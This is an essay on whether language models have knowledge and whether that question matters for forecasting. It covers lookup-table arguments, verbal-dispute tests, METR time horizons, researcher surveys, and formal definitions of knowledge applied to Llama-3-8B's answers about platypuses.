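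Nobody could build this machine. If each word of a 500-word conversation had only ten sensible continuations, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised a version of the example in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says the size doesn't matter, because if intelligence were simply the right behaviour, even an impossible machine with that behaviour would have to be intelligent.

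He is right about that, and the same goes for knowledge. For example, 2,000 medicines form about two million pairs, and a computer can easily store a table with a verdict on each pair. The hospital's warning program could be just this table. It would be reliable on every pair but would know nothing about medicine, except in the lightweight sense of "know".

So capability of this kind isn't knowledge. Defenders can fall back on the weaker claim that capability is very good evidence of knowledge, which is all an inference to the best explanation needs. The size of Block's table then becomes relevant after all. A language model is far too small to store an answer to everything people ask it, so something else must explain its success. Maudlin answers that language models prove only that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be smaller than the universe. But he assumes that they are unintelligent.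 We can tell that a table is unintelligent because we know it only retrieves what somebody put there, and nobody has shown that a language model does only that.

None of this is a problem for the view that only capability matters. The hospital would be glad to have the table. It might prefer a pharmacologist when a new medicine arrives, since the table would have no entry for it and the pharmacologist could make an informed guess, but handling new medicines is also a capability.

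### Whether knowing the mechanism changes the evidence

If behaviour is only evidence, other evidence can outweigh it. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues compare people and language models by their outputs as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. In Vannacci's view, nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, but we know how language models work because people designed them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. Vannacci concludes that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without adding intelligence.

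The asymmetry is real, but Vannacci makes too much of it. Treating token prediction as a full explanation is the redescription fallacy again. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that he and his colleagues and their field had built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci also sets a standard that no computer could meet. He allows that a machine could in principle have general intelligence, but only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. A computer's workings account for everything it does, so a test of intelligence shouldn't require otherwise.

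Maudlin has a better version of the argument. Most people can tell at a glance that something in a grocery shop is a piece of fruit. But a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that a lot of people had been making convincing imitation fruit and that the shop might stock it. Similarly, a good answer from a person is strong evidence of intelligence because we know roughly what sort of thing produced it, but a good answer from a system that engineers built to produce good answers is weaker evidence. Considering where an answer came from is part of weighing all the evidence, so it isn't the bias against machines that Chen and colleagues suggest it is.

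This seems correct, and it counts against treating people and models exactly alike, but it doesn't imply that models know nothing. A shopper who suspects that fruit is imitation can cut it open, and researchers can similarly examine the inside of a language model. One participant in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers, pointed to studies of the circuits inside models, whose findings would be very hard to explain if models only blended their training examples. But anyone who uses such studies to show that a model knows things is no longer judging by capability alone.

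Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, thinks no investigation is necessary. Stage magicians use sleight of hand, so we know they aren't doing real magic, however good the trick. In his view, computers likewise use methods that can only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning.

Some simulations are also the real thing, which is a problem for the comparison. A program that simulates adding up a bill has added it up, whereas a conjuror who pretends to saw someone in half hasn't done it. Feser takes intelligence to consist in forming concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one to another, and it is unclear whether reasoning is more like the addition or the conjuring trick. People can mean things even though their brain cells, too, respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to meanings.

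### Testing what the builders aimed at

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accuses Chen and colleagues of circular reasoning. Engineers optimise a language model to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. If we then treat such text as evidence of thought, we are using the same standard to build the system and to judge it. Salvaggio would say only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law.

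Whether this circularity is a problem depends on what the test is for. Engineers who design a bridge to carry lorries and then test it by driving lorries over it aren't arguing in a circle, because carrying lorries is what they want the bridge to do. Salvaggio more or less accepts this for programming, where code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. But passing the bar exam matters only as a sign of wider legal ability, and training a machine for the exam may make it a worse sign. So the charge of circularity is a good reason to doubt that exam results show knowledge or wider capability, but not a reason to doubt capabilities that someone has tested directly.

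*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a related complaint from François Chollet, that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure skill, and developers can raise a model's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. Held-out tests help with this, as does rewording the questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make this sort of objection to Chen and colleagues at greater length and add another. They say that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that companies increasingly train models on material resembling the tests. They cite a study of medical questions in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after small changes. Accuracy without those inputs suggests that the models had learned more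 about the test than about medicine.

This is a strong objection to some of the evidence for AGI, but it is about capability being measured badly, so someone who thinks only capability matters should welcome it. Gary Marcus, one of the three, also co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which is itself a set of tests, so he evidently doesn't object to judging by tests in principle. Some of the limits the three describe also quickly became outdated. They played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems early in 2026, and AI systems have since solved much harder ones.

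Their other objection is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models and human evaluators often agreed in their ratings of how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin, the humans lowered their confidence or held back, while the models stayed confident even if the prompt said that the evidence was uncertain.

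Expressing too much confidence is itself behaviour, and the researchers found it by asking for more than a final rating. The example therefore doesn't count against the claim that capability is knowledge, although it would if the difference were invisible from outside. It shows that a crude test can miss a difference that a better one detects.

### What a test of ability leaves out

Most of these replies don't refute the claim that only capability matters, because they address whether good behaviour amounts to something more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the claim to policy, recommending that governments watch for three capabilities, in cyberattacks, virology and autonomous AI research, rather than wait for AGI. A system that lacks a physical skill such as folding clothes might not qualify as AGI but could still threaten national security.

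A reader of Feser's blog similarly argued that if computers could do any human job and make scientific discoveries unaided, the consequences would be enormous whether they were intelligent or only simulating intelligence. Another reader asked Feser to name a behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never manage. A third replied on Feser's behalf that his argument doesn't depend on how good the simulation gets. If so, Feser could be right and we would still learn nothing from his argument about what computers will do.

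A claim that a model doesn't know something can help us predict what it will do, if the claim is specific enough. In the discussion on his blog, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter argued that language models decide cases like law students and not like judges. Judges sometimes decide on grounds of policy or politics and then write an opinion that mentions only the law, so the real reasons are missing from the opinions a model is trained on. One participant objected that this would make models ignorant, not unintelligent. That makes the example useful for the question of knowledge, because it specifies what models don't know and why, and anyone can check it by comparing their verdicts with those of judges. Another participant thought that further training could overcome the problem.

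The claim also leaves out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. Burnell and colleagues point out that how a system behaves in use depends on these as well as on what it can do. The hospital's program might be able to recognise every dangerous combination, and so get full marks on a test of its abilities, but still leave out a warning when a doctor seems sure of the prescription. The engineers fixing it would want to know whether it had lacked the information or had it and failed to pass it on, because more data about medicines would help only in the first case.

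## The view that arguing over the word does not help forecasting

An engineer repairing the hospital's warning program may need to find out what information it has stored. But some people think that asking whether such programs know anything does not help someone forecast what they will do by 2030.

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Sam, agree about everything language models can do today. They also give the same probability that models will be doing most of a pharmacist's work by the end of 2030, and they agree on the probability of any other achievement we ask about. But Ruth says models know things, and Sam says they don't. If Sam adopted Ruth's view, he would have no reason to change any of his probabilities, so settling their disagreement wouldn't improve the forecast.

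To put this more exactly, let *F* be some future achievement, *E* everything Ruth and Sam accept about how models work and perform, and *K* the claim that models know things. The objection is that

P(*F* | *E* and *K*) = P(*F* | *E* and not *K*)

This is true if *K* only restates what is already in *E*, but not if learning that *K* is true would give a forecaster new information, such as that models will cope with problems unlike any they have seen.

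The argument works for Ruth and Sam because they agree on everything else by stipulation. Real people rarely check whether they do. Someone who says that models know nothing often also expects them to fail at something, so the two sides disagree about what models will do as well as about the word. It would therefore help to have a way to tell whether a disagreement is only about the word.

### Telling whether a dispute is verbal

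A verbal dispute is a disagreement that disappears once the parties stop using the contested word and say what they mean. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), takes his main example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. Their disagreement ends once they say what they mean by "going round". He goes round the squirrel if it means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

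For Chalmers, a dispute over a sentence is verbal if the parties disagree about what some expression in it means and the dispute arises wholly from that. Since people often can't say what they mean by a word, he recommends a test that doesn't require a definition:

1. Ban the suspect word, along with its close synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
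3. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about if we ban the word "planet". But two philosophers who argue about free will may still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible for what they do, even without the term "free will".

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word X with numbered terms, X₁, X₂ and so on. Let knowledge₁ be what Paul calls instrumental knowledge, and knowledge₂ what she calls worldly knowledge. Ruth and Sam may well agree that a model has a lot of knowledge₁ and less knowledge₂. If they also agree about what each kind allows a model to do, it matters little which one should be called "knowledge".

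Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, had popularised a similar method on internet forums. *Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) names it after a party game in which players must get a partner to say a word without using it themselves. In the post's example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, meaning that it causes vibrations in the air. Barry says that it doesn't, meaning that nobody hears it. Each would accept what the other means. *Disputing Definitions*, a companion post, describes how such an argument starts when both people think they are arguing about trees.

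Yudkowsky adds that instead of inventing a new word to replace the banned one, we should describe what we expect to observe and what we think is happening inside. He also points out that a shared word can hide a disagreement. He guesses that if we ask a group of futurists whether there will be artificial intelligence in thirty years, at least half will say yes and congratulate each other on agreeing. But if they have to describe what they expect without using the term, they may find that they expect very different things.

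The test has an exception, because some words may be so basic that we have no other words for stating the disagreement. Two people could agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree, apparently about something real, over whether the mouse is conscious. Chalmers calls such disputes "bedrock" and says that some philosophers might put "know" in this group. Other philosophers are wary of calling disputes merely verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that philosophers usually choose their words with care, so anyone who calls one of their debates merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof.

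The objection about forecasting doesn't need to meet that burden. Even if "know" is bedrock and Ruth and Sam deeply disagree about whether models know things, they still agree about everything models will do. A dispute can be real without helping a forecaster, so this objection is easier to defend than the claim that the whole debate is about words.

### One exchange without the word

Consider a more typical pair. Nadia says that a certain model can answer chemistry questions but doesn't know chemistry. Omar says that of course it does, because it passed the exam. We ask them to carry on without "know", "understand", "grasp" or any similar word, and to say what they expect to happen. They might come up with three tests (the figures are invented):

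| Test | Nadia expects | Omar expects |
|---|---|---|
| New problems: predict the main product of 100 reactions that chemists first reported after the model's training ended | 35 right | 80 right |
| Error detection: find the dangerous mistakes that a chemist has planted in 50 laboratory procedures | 15 found | 45 found |
| Consistency: answer 100 questions, each put in five different ways, such as by a compound's name and by its formula | same answer all five times for 40 questions | same answer all five times for 90 questions |

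If these are their answers, they had a real disagreement all along. It matters for forecasting, because a model that misses 35 of 50 dangerous mistakes won't be supervising a laboratory soon. They can settle it by running the tests, without first defining knowledge.

But suppose Nadia gives the same figures as Omar and still says that something is missing. If she says the model has only memorised its answers, she should not have expected it to get 80 new reactions right. She might say instead that one part of the model handles names and an unrelated part handles formulas. This is the kind of claim about a model's internal workings that Budding's account of tacit knowledge describes, and researchers could test it by altering one part and seeing which answers change. It also gives Nadia a reason to expect errors when the question is put in a sixth way. If she does expect them, she and Omar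 have another disagreement about performance.

Finally, she might say that the model's words aren't *about* molecules. If we ban "about" as well and she can't name anything she expects the model to do differently, the rest of the dispute is either verbal or bedrock, and Omar can make his forecast without settling it.

Most arguments about models are probably partly about performance and partly about words. *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, a forum post from 2023, separates several things that people might mean by saying that a model understands something: that its weights contain a procedure that represents the thing; that it has a general ability to reason, which covers this thing among many others; that it can also tell its own picture of the world from the world itself; or that it thinks in the slow, deliberate way people sometimes do. The post treats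 the claim about representation as pretty obviously true and says that models did not yet think deliberately. That second claim is specific enough for us to tell that it needs another look, because developers have since trained models to work through problems in writing before they answer.

The test can also be unfair to people who have noticed something they can't yet state precisely. A chemist who has used a model for months may base her claim that it doesn't know chemistry on fifty small incidents, most of which she has forgotten. Her claim is evidence about the model, and a forecaster would do better to ask her for some of the incidents than to dismiss it as a quibble about a word. The record of such warnings would show how well they have predicted what models can't do.

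### Forecasting without the word

One way forecasters avoid words such as "know" and "think" is to define what they are forecasting by its effects. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. By this definition, a collection of narrow programs could be transformative if together they changed the economy enough, while a machine with a mind just like ours would not be if it had little effect.

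This definition avoids arguments about minds, but people may still disagree about whether they are living through an industrial revolution. In a 2020 report for the same organisation, Ajeya Cotra made the idea easier to measure by tying it roughly to a tenfold rise in the world economy's growth rate.

Prediction platforms need something stricter because they have to score their users. They attach resolution criteria to each question, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding the answer. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions to try to expose it as a machine, do well on exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car from its instructions. Someone who thinks models know nothing and someone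 who thinks they know a great deal can both forecast the date, and they should agree on whose forecast was closer.

Resolution criteria cover only what they mention. A system might make important discoveries in chemistry and still not count because it can't assemble the car the criteria require, so the exact wording matters a good deal to anyone who has made a bet. Chalmers imagines a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel, and says we could settle who gets it just by settling how people use the words. Reading the rules of a competition carefully is worthwhile, but we learn nothing more about the man or the squirrel by doing so.

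### Measuring the length of tasks

Forecasters can also measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. A curve of this type has the form

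P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's "50% time horizon". If *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. For example, with *h* at two hours and *b* at 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person half an hour.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-5, released that August, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. At that pace, the horizon would pass 16 hours in the spring of 2027. METR's tasks stopped being hard enough about a year before that. In May 2026, when METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

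Ruth and Sam can both use this trend without discussing whether GPT-5 knows how to program, but they could easily read too much into it. METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, because the test tasks are self-contained and easy to score, while most jobs involve other people and a lot of background information. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticizes the many readers who took the original study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It argues that the study provides little evidence about AGI, by which it means AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. So even when a trend is well measured, we need a further argument to connect it to whatever we want to forecast.

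The average also hides differences between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding whether to give GPT-5 a task needs to know which group it belongs to, and neither the average nor a general verdict on whether GPT-5 knows how to program would help with that.

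More recently, METR measured how fast Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was improving its models. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI doing research work.

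Other people can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the remaining evidence is also fairly weak. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model estimate their productivity at about 12 times its normal level, on average. That figure is hard to reconcile with only a doubling in the rate of progress, unless people overestimate how much AI helps them or something else limits progress.

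Even so, the assessment changed people's forecasts. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that many people now expect powerful AI sooner than they did before. They changed their minds because of growth rates, interviews and the apparent lack of bottlenecks. METR didn't have to decide whether Claude knows any machine learning, and it's hard to see how either answer would have changed its estimate.

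### When the wording changes the forecast

The best evidence against this view comes from surveys of AI researchers, in which a small change of wording moved the forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Each researcher was randomly assigned one of two descriptions of full automation. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

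The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of automating every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2116.

These dates seem to be in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but it was 69 years later. Earlier surveys also had this gap, which was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. The dates are now old, but their age can't explain a difference between two questions in the same survey.

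Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group contained more optimists. The group asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, so they may have been picturing a real surgeon's day while the other group was thinking about tasks in the abstract. People also tended to expect automation later when they were given dates and asked for probabilities than when they were given probabilities and asked for dates.

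This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks words make no difference to forecasts, but less so for the objection about knowledge. Grace and colleagues varied the description of the event people were forecasting. They didn't ask anyone whether current models know things, so the survey doesn't show that answering that question would have changed a forecast or made one more accurate.

But the survey does suggest that talk of knowledge could affect forecasts. If experts' forecasts can differ by 69 years because one group read "task" and the other "occupation", then a briefing that opens by saying models don't really know anything might well push forecasts later, even among people who accept the same facts about performance. That shift would be a bias in the forecasters, since the wording adds no information about AI. The remedy, as in the chemistry example, would be to replace the word with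 specific claims and see whether the forecast changes.

### Whether AGI is worth forecasting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, go further and doubt that "AGI" is a useful target. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, after the release of OpenAI's model o3 revived the argument about whether AGI was already here. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, they argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and that AI's effects will depend on its gradual spread through society, not on sudden breakthroughs.

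They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first test was unmistakable and had immediate consequences for every government. If a company announced that it had built AGI by some definition, a hospital would still have to find out what the system was good at, fit it into existing work, train staff and settle who was liable for mistakes. On this view, a business or a government couldn't work out what to do next from the announcement alone.

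They are surely right that the announcement would tell us little, given how much the definitions differ. The claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually is less certain. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a delay in hospitals, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has seen it. METR's assessment suggests this is already happening at Anthropic. If AI research keeps speeding up as a result, capabilities could change very quickly while most businesses are still learning to use the previous year's models. A forecaster could track this by measuring how much AI research speeds up, without calling anything AGI.

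Forecasters would still need definitions if they gave up the term "AGI", because they have to say what would count as a forecast coming true. It is worth debating which target is most useful, since the survey shows how much can depend on the description. But forecasters can usually describe a target without deciding whether today's models know anything. Even for a question about when an AI will "know as much medicine as a doctor", its writer only has to say what will count, such as making the right diagnosis as often as doctors do.

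If "knowledge" means an accurate internal model that works in unfamiliar situations, it may well be relevant to a forecast, whatever the target, because it could be a cause of success. The forecaster should then ask whether systems have such a model and how much it helps them, which can be done without using the word "knowledge".

None of this settles whether we should take a chatbot's word for things. Ruth and Sam could agree that a chatbot is right about the dose of a medicine 99 times in 100 and still disagree about whether a patient can learn the dose by being *told* it, as she might by a pharmacist, or is only reading a reliable instrument. They might also disagree about who should be responsible when the chatbot is wrong. A hospital that lets patients use the chatbot may have to answer these questions, even though a forecaster can leave them open.

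## How the answer changes with the definition of knowledge

Ruth and Sam agree about everything models do, and may disagree about whether models know things only because they define knowledge differently. Under Chalmers' test, they would drop the word. They could instead keep it, agree on a definition and see whether they still disagree. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. They also surveyed philosophers and computer scientists about the definitions and about whether models can know things.

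### Five definitions

In the formulas below, *p* is a claim (such as "platypuses are mammals"), B*p* means "the model believes *p*", and K*p* means "the model knows *p*". The formulas are slightly simpler than the originals.

Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that knowledge is merely true belief, with no justification required. This is close to the lightweight sense of "know", except that he expected anyone who holds a belief to hold some others with it. Fierro and colleagues turn this expectation into a requirement that the model believe everything that follows from what it knows, a kind of condition philosophers call closure.

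K*p* if and only if *p* is true, B*p*, and B*q* for every *q* that *p* implies

A model that knows platypuses are mammals must then believe that they are animals, have backbones, and so on. This is stricter than Sartwell's own view, at least in the passage that Fierro and colleagues quote, where he requires only some related beliefs.

Justified true belief is the traditional analysis. If *t*:*p* means that *t* is a justification for *p*, the condition is

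K*p* if and only if *p* is true, B*p*, and *t*:*p* for some *t*

Fierro and colleagues cite Robert Nozick here, which is an odd choice, because he is best known for replacing justification with a different condition. Alspector-Kelly explains in *Epistemic Closure* that Nozick held you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. A model could meet this condition quite easily for the claim that platypuses are mammals. If they weren't, zoologists would have written something different, and a model trained on their writing would probably say something different too. The model would fail to meet the condition for a true, flattering story about a king that chroniclers would have told even if it were false. Most epistemologists now reject Nozick's condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it gives different results from a test that requires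 reasons.

The definition of knowledge as primitive comes from Timothy Williamson. Wright (2017), in *The Variability of Knows*, describes it as a reaction to decades of failed attempts to repair the traditional analysis after Gettier. On this view, knowing is a basic state of its own, and we can't break it down into belief plus other ingredients. Fierro and colleagues therefore give only two rules that the state must obey:

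K(*p* → *q*) → (K*p* → K*q*)

not K(contradiction)

On this version of the definition, a model that knows *p*, and knows that *p* implies *q*, also knows *q*, and no model knows a contradiction. This version drops the rule that whatever is known is true. Williamson would surely object, because in *Knowledge First* he treats knowledge as a state that nobody can be in towards a falsehood. Someone who thought that truth was relative to the believer might not mind, but the Williamson paper cited, *Knowledge, context, and the agent's point of view* (2005), criticises relativism about truth.

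Under the virtue definition, knowledge is true belief that comes from an intellectual virtue, which Ernest Sosa described, roughly, as a quality that helps someone get more truth and less error. The formula looks the same as for justified true belief, but *t* now stands for the working of a virtue instead of a reason the model could give. A model's answer that platypuses are mammals would qualify as knowledge if it came from a dependable way of storing and retrieving facts about animals, but not if it came from agreeing with whatever the question suggests.

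Finally, Fierro and colleagues define knowledge as predictive accuracy:

K*p* only if B*p* and P(B*q* | *p* implies *q*) > 0.95

Under the definition that Fierro and colleagues associate with J. L. Austin, a model that knows *p* must believe *p* and be very likely, say with a probability of 0.95, to believe any given consequence of it. This is the closure definition with some mistakes allowed. The belief must also be useful, which researchers could measure by how few errors the model makes on a relevant benchmark. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* quotes Austin for a different idea, that to know something you need to rule out the alternatives that matter in the circumstances. To know by sight that an animal is a platypus, you might have to rule out that it is a beaver, but not that it is a robot.

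### What one model said about platypuses

Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The model gave its most probable reply each time, so the results did not depend on random sampling. Its replies were that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but its answer to whether mammals lay eggs was no. Like GPT-4's answers about balancing, these replies are useful only as an illustration.

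The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but denied that some mammals lay eggs. It didn't believe everything that followed from its other answers, so it fails the closure definition. It's harder to say which of the two facts it fails to know, because the conclusion depends on both and the failure counts equally against each.

The model meets the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, at least if giving good reasons counts as justification. Fierro and colleagues prompted the model to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, and its explanation was that they are warm-blooded, have fur and produce milk. A biology teacher would accept those reasons, though they may not be what produced the model's original one-line answer.

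The model also passes the test of predictive accuracy, because it got most of the consequences right, including the fur and the milk. But with a threshold of 0.95, a model that makes one mistake needs at least 20 correct answers to pass, and Fierro and colleagues print only a handful. Saying that Llama passes therefore assumes it would have done well on many more questions, which seems likely for such a familiar animal. A larger problem is that any claim has endlessly many consequences, most of them trivial. For example, if platypuses are mammals, then they are either mammals or fish. The percentage of correct answers depends on which consequences the tester includes, much as a model's reliability depends on which questions we group together. Requiring the belief to be useful helps exclude the trivial consequences, but it doesn't determine exactly which ones to test.

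These answers alone don't settle whether the model knows something under either of the remaining definitions. Under the virtue definition, that depends on how the model arrived at them. If knowledge is primitive, we would need a way to recognise the basic state of knowing, and the two rules don't provide one.

The contradiction may also be less serious than it looks. People say that birds fly without meaning that penguins do, and "mammals do not lay eggs" could be the same sort of loose generalisation. In its step-by-step answer, the model wrote that platypuses lay eggs, unlike most other mammals, and that monotremes (the group platypuses belong to) are mammals that lay eggs, so it could state the consequence it was supposed to be missing. But when asked what a mammal is, it listed giving birth to live young "rather than laying eggs" as a key characteristic, which sounds more like a definition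 than a loose generalisation. An examiner who got these answers from a student would ask about the platypus before deciding anything. One small model's answers about one animal can't show how often models contradict themselves, but researchers have measured this across many questions.

### Whether people would pass

If the closure definition denied knowledge to people as well, a model's failure to meet it would tell us little. In its strict form, it does deny it. Fierro and colleagues write the rule roughly as

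B⁺*p* → ((*p* → *q*) → B⁺*q*)

where B⁺ is the kind of belief that knowledge requires. In standard logic, "if *p* then *q*" is true whenever *q* is true, even if the two have nothing to do with each other. "If platypuses are mammals, then Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia" counts as true. Read literally, then, the rule says that anyone who knows that platypuses are mammals believes every truth there is.

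They presumably mean that *q* must follow logically from *p*, but even this requirement is too strict. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but a grandmaster who can't tell you the answer still knows the rules.

Alspector-Kelly makes the same objection to the simplest closure principle, which says that if you know *P*, and *P* implies *Q*, then you know *Q*. Nobody would expect you to know *Q* if you had no idea that *P* implied it. He prefers a weaker principle:

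If you know *P*, and believe *Q* because *P* implies it, then you know *Q*.

This principle specifies when an inference gives someone new knowledge. Unlike the closure definition, it doesn't imply that a person who fails to draw the inference never knew the premises. Under this principle, Llama's denial that mammals lay eggs is no evidence against its knowing that platypuses are mammals. Most of the philosophical debate about closure concerns principles like this one, so that debate gives little support to using closure as a test for models.

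Some philosophers reject even the weaker principle. In Fred Dretske's example, you see a zebra at the zoo and know that it is a zebra. If it's a zebra, it isn't a mule disguised as one. But you haven't checked for paint, and Dretske thought you didn't know that it wasn't a disguised mule. Nozick's condition gives the same result, because you would still believe it was a zebra if it were a well-disguised mule. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that you could know it's a zebra without knowing that it isn't a painted mule. But Nozick, whom Fierro and colleagues cite for justified true belief, also thought that someone could know a fact without knowing everything it obviously implies.

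Contradictions still matter. If someone said that platypuses were mammals but denied that they were animals, we would wonder whether she knew what "mammal" meant. A fairer test would be to point out the contradiction and see which claim is withdrawn. As Alspector-Kelly mentions, people who notice that *P* implies *Q* sometimes give up *P* instead of accepting *Q*. If a model withdraws the claim that mammals don't lay eggs, it is treating that generalisation as a rule of thumb and "platypuses are mammals" as a fact, as a person would. If it decides that platypuses can't be mammals, or changes its mind each time someone asks, we have much less reason to say it knew that they were. People would usually pass this test on familiar subjects, and Llama more or less passed it when it worked through the question step by step. The strict version of closure doesn't help a sceptic who wants to separate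 people from models, because that takes a version that people generally pass and models generally fail.

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues received 105 responses to their survey. They gave an example to motivate the definitions of knowledge, asked people to rate an informal wording of each, and then asked whether language models know things now and whether they could in principle.

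| | Models know things now: yes | Models know things now: no | Models could in principle: yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 11% | 54% | 24% |
| Computer scientists | 34% | 31% | 55% |

About a third of each group said neither yes nor no about current models, which in this case meant the models of 2024.

The figures for what is possible in principle are a clue to how much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "know". Anyone who thinks models know things now should also think that they could, so at least 13% of the philosophers and 21% of the computer scientists thought that models could know things but didn't say that they already did. Their definitions of knowledge don't exclude language models in principle, and better models or better evidence might have changed their answer. Neither would persuade someone who thinks that no language model could ever know anything.

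The sample has serious limits. Fierro and colleagues recruited unpaid participants through mailing lists and their own contacts at other universities, so people with a particular interest in the subject were probably more likely to reply. The 23-point gap between the groups over current models is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even if each group had only 40 members. But another sample of computer scientists could easily have reversed their near-even split. The totals also don't show whether the groups differed because they defined knowledge differently or because they had different opinions of the models.

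The answers about definitions seem to depend a lot on how the question is put. In the survey by Fierro and colleagues, 84% rejected the definition of knowledge as primitive. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,025 of them answered a question about the analysis of knowledge: 31% leaned towards there being no analysis, 32% favoured an analysis other than justified true belief, and only 24% favoured justified true belief. Saying that knowledge has no analysis isn't quite the same as accepting Williamson's view that it is primitive, but the two are close enough for the difference between the surveys to be striking. The informal wording in Fierro and colleagues' survey may have made the view sound worse than it is.

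The PhilPapers survey also included a question about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Of the philosophers who responded, 67% leaned towards saying there was no understanding and 18% towards saying there was. They answered before ChatGPT existed, so philosophers' doubts about language models are probably not just a reaction to the mistakes of early chatbots.

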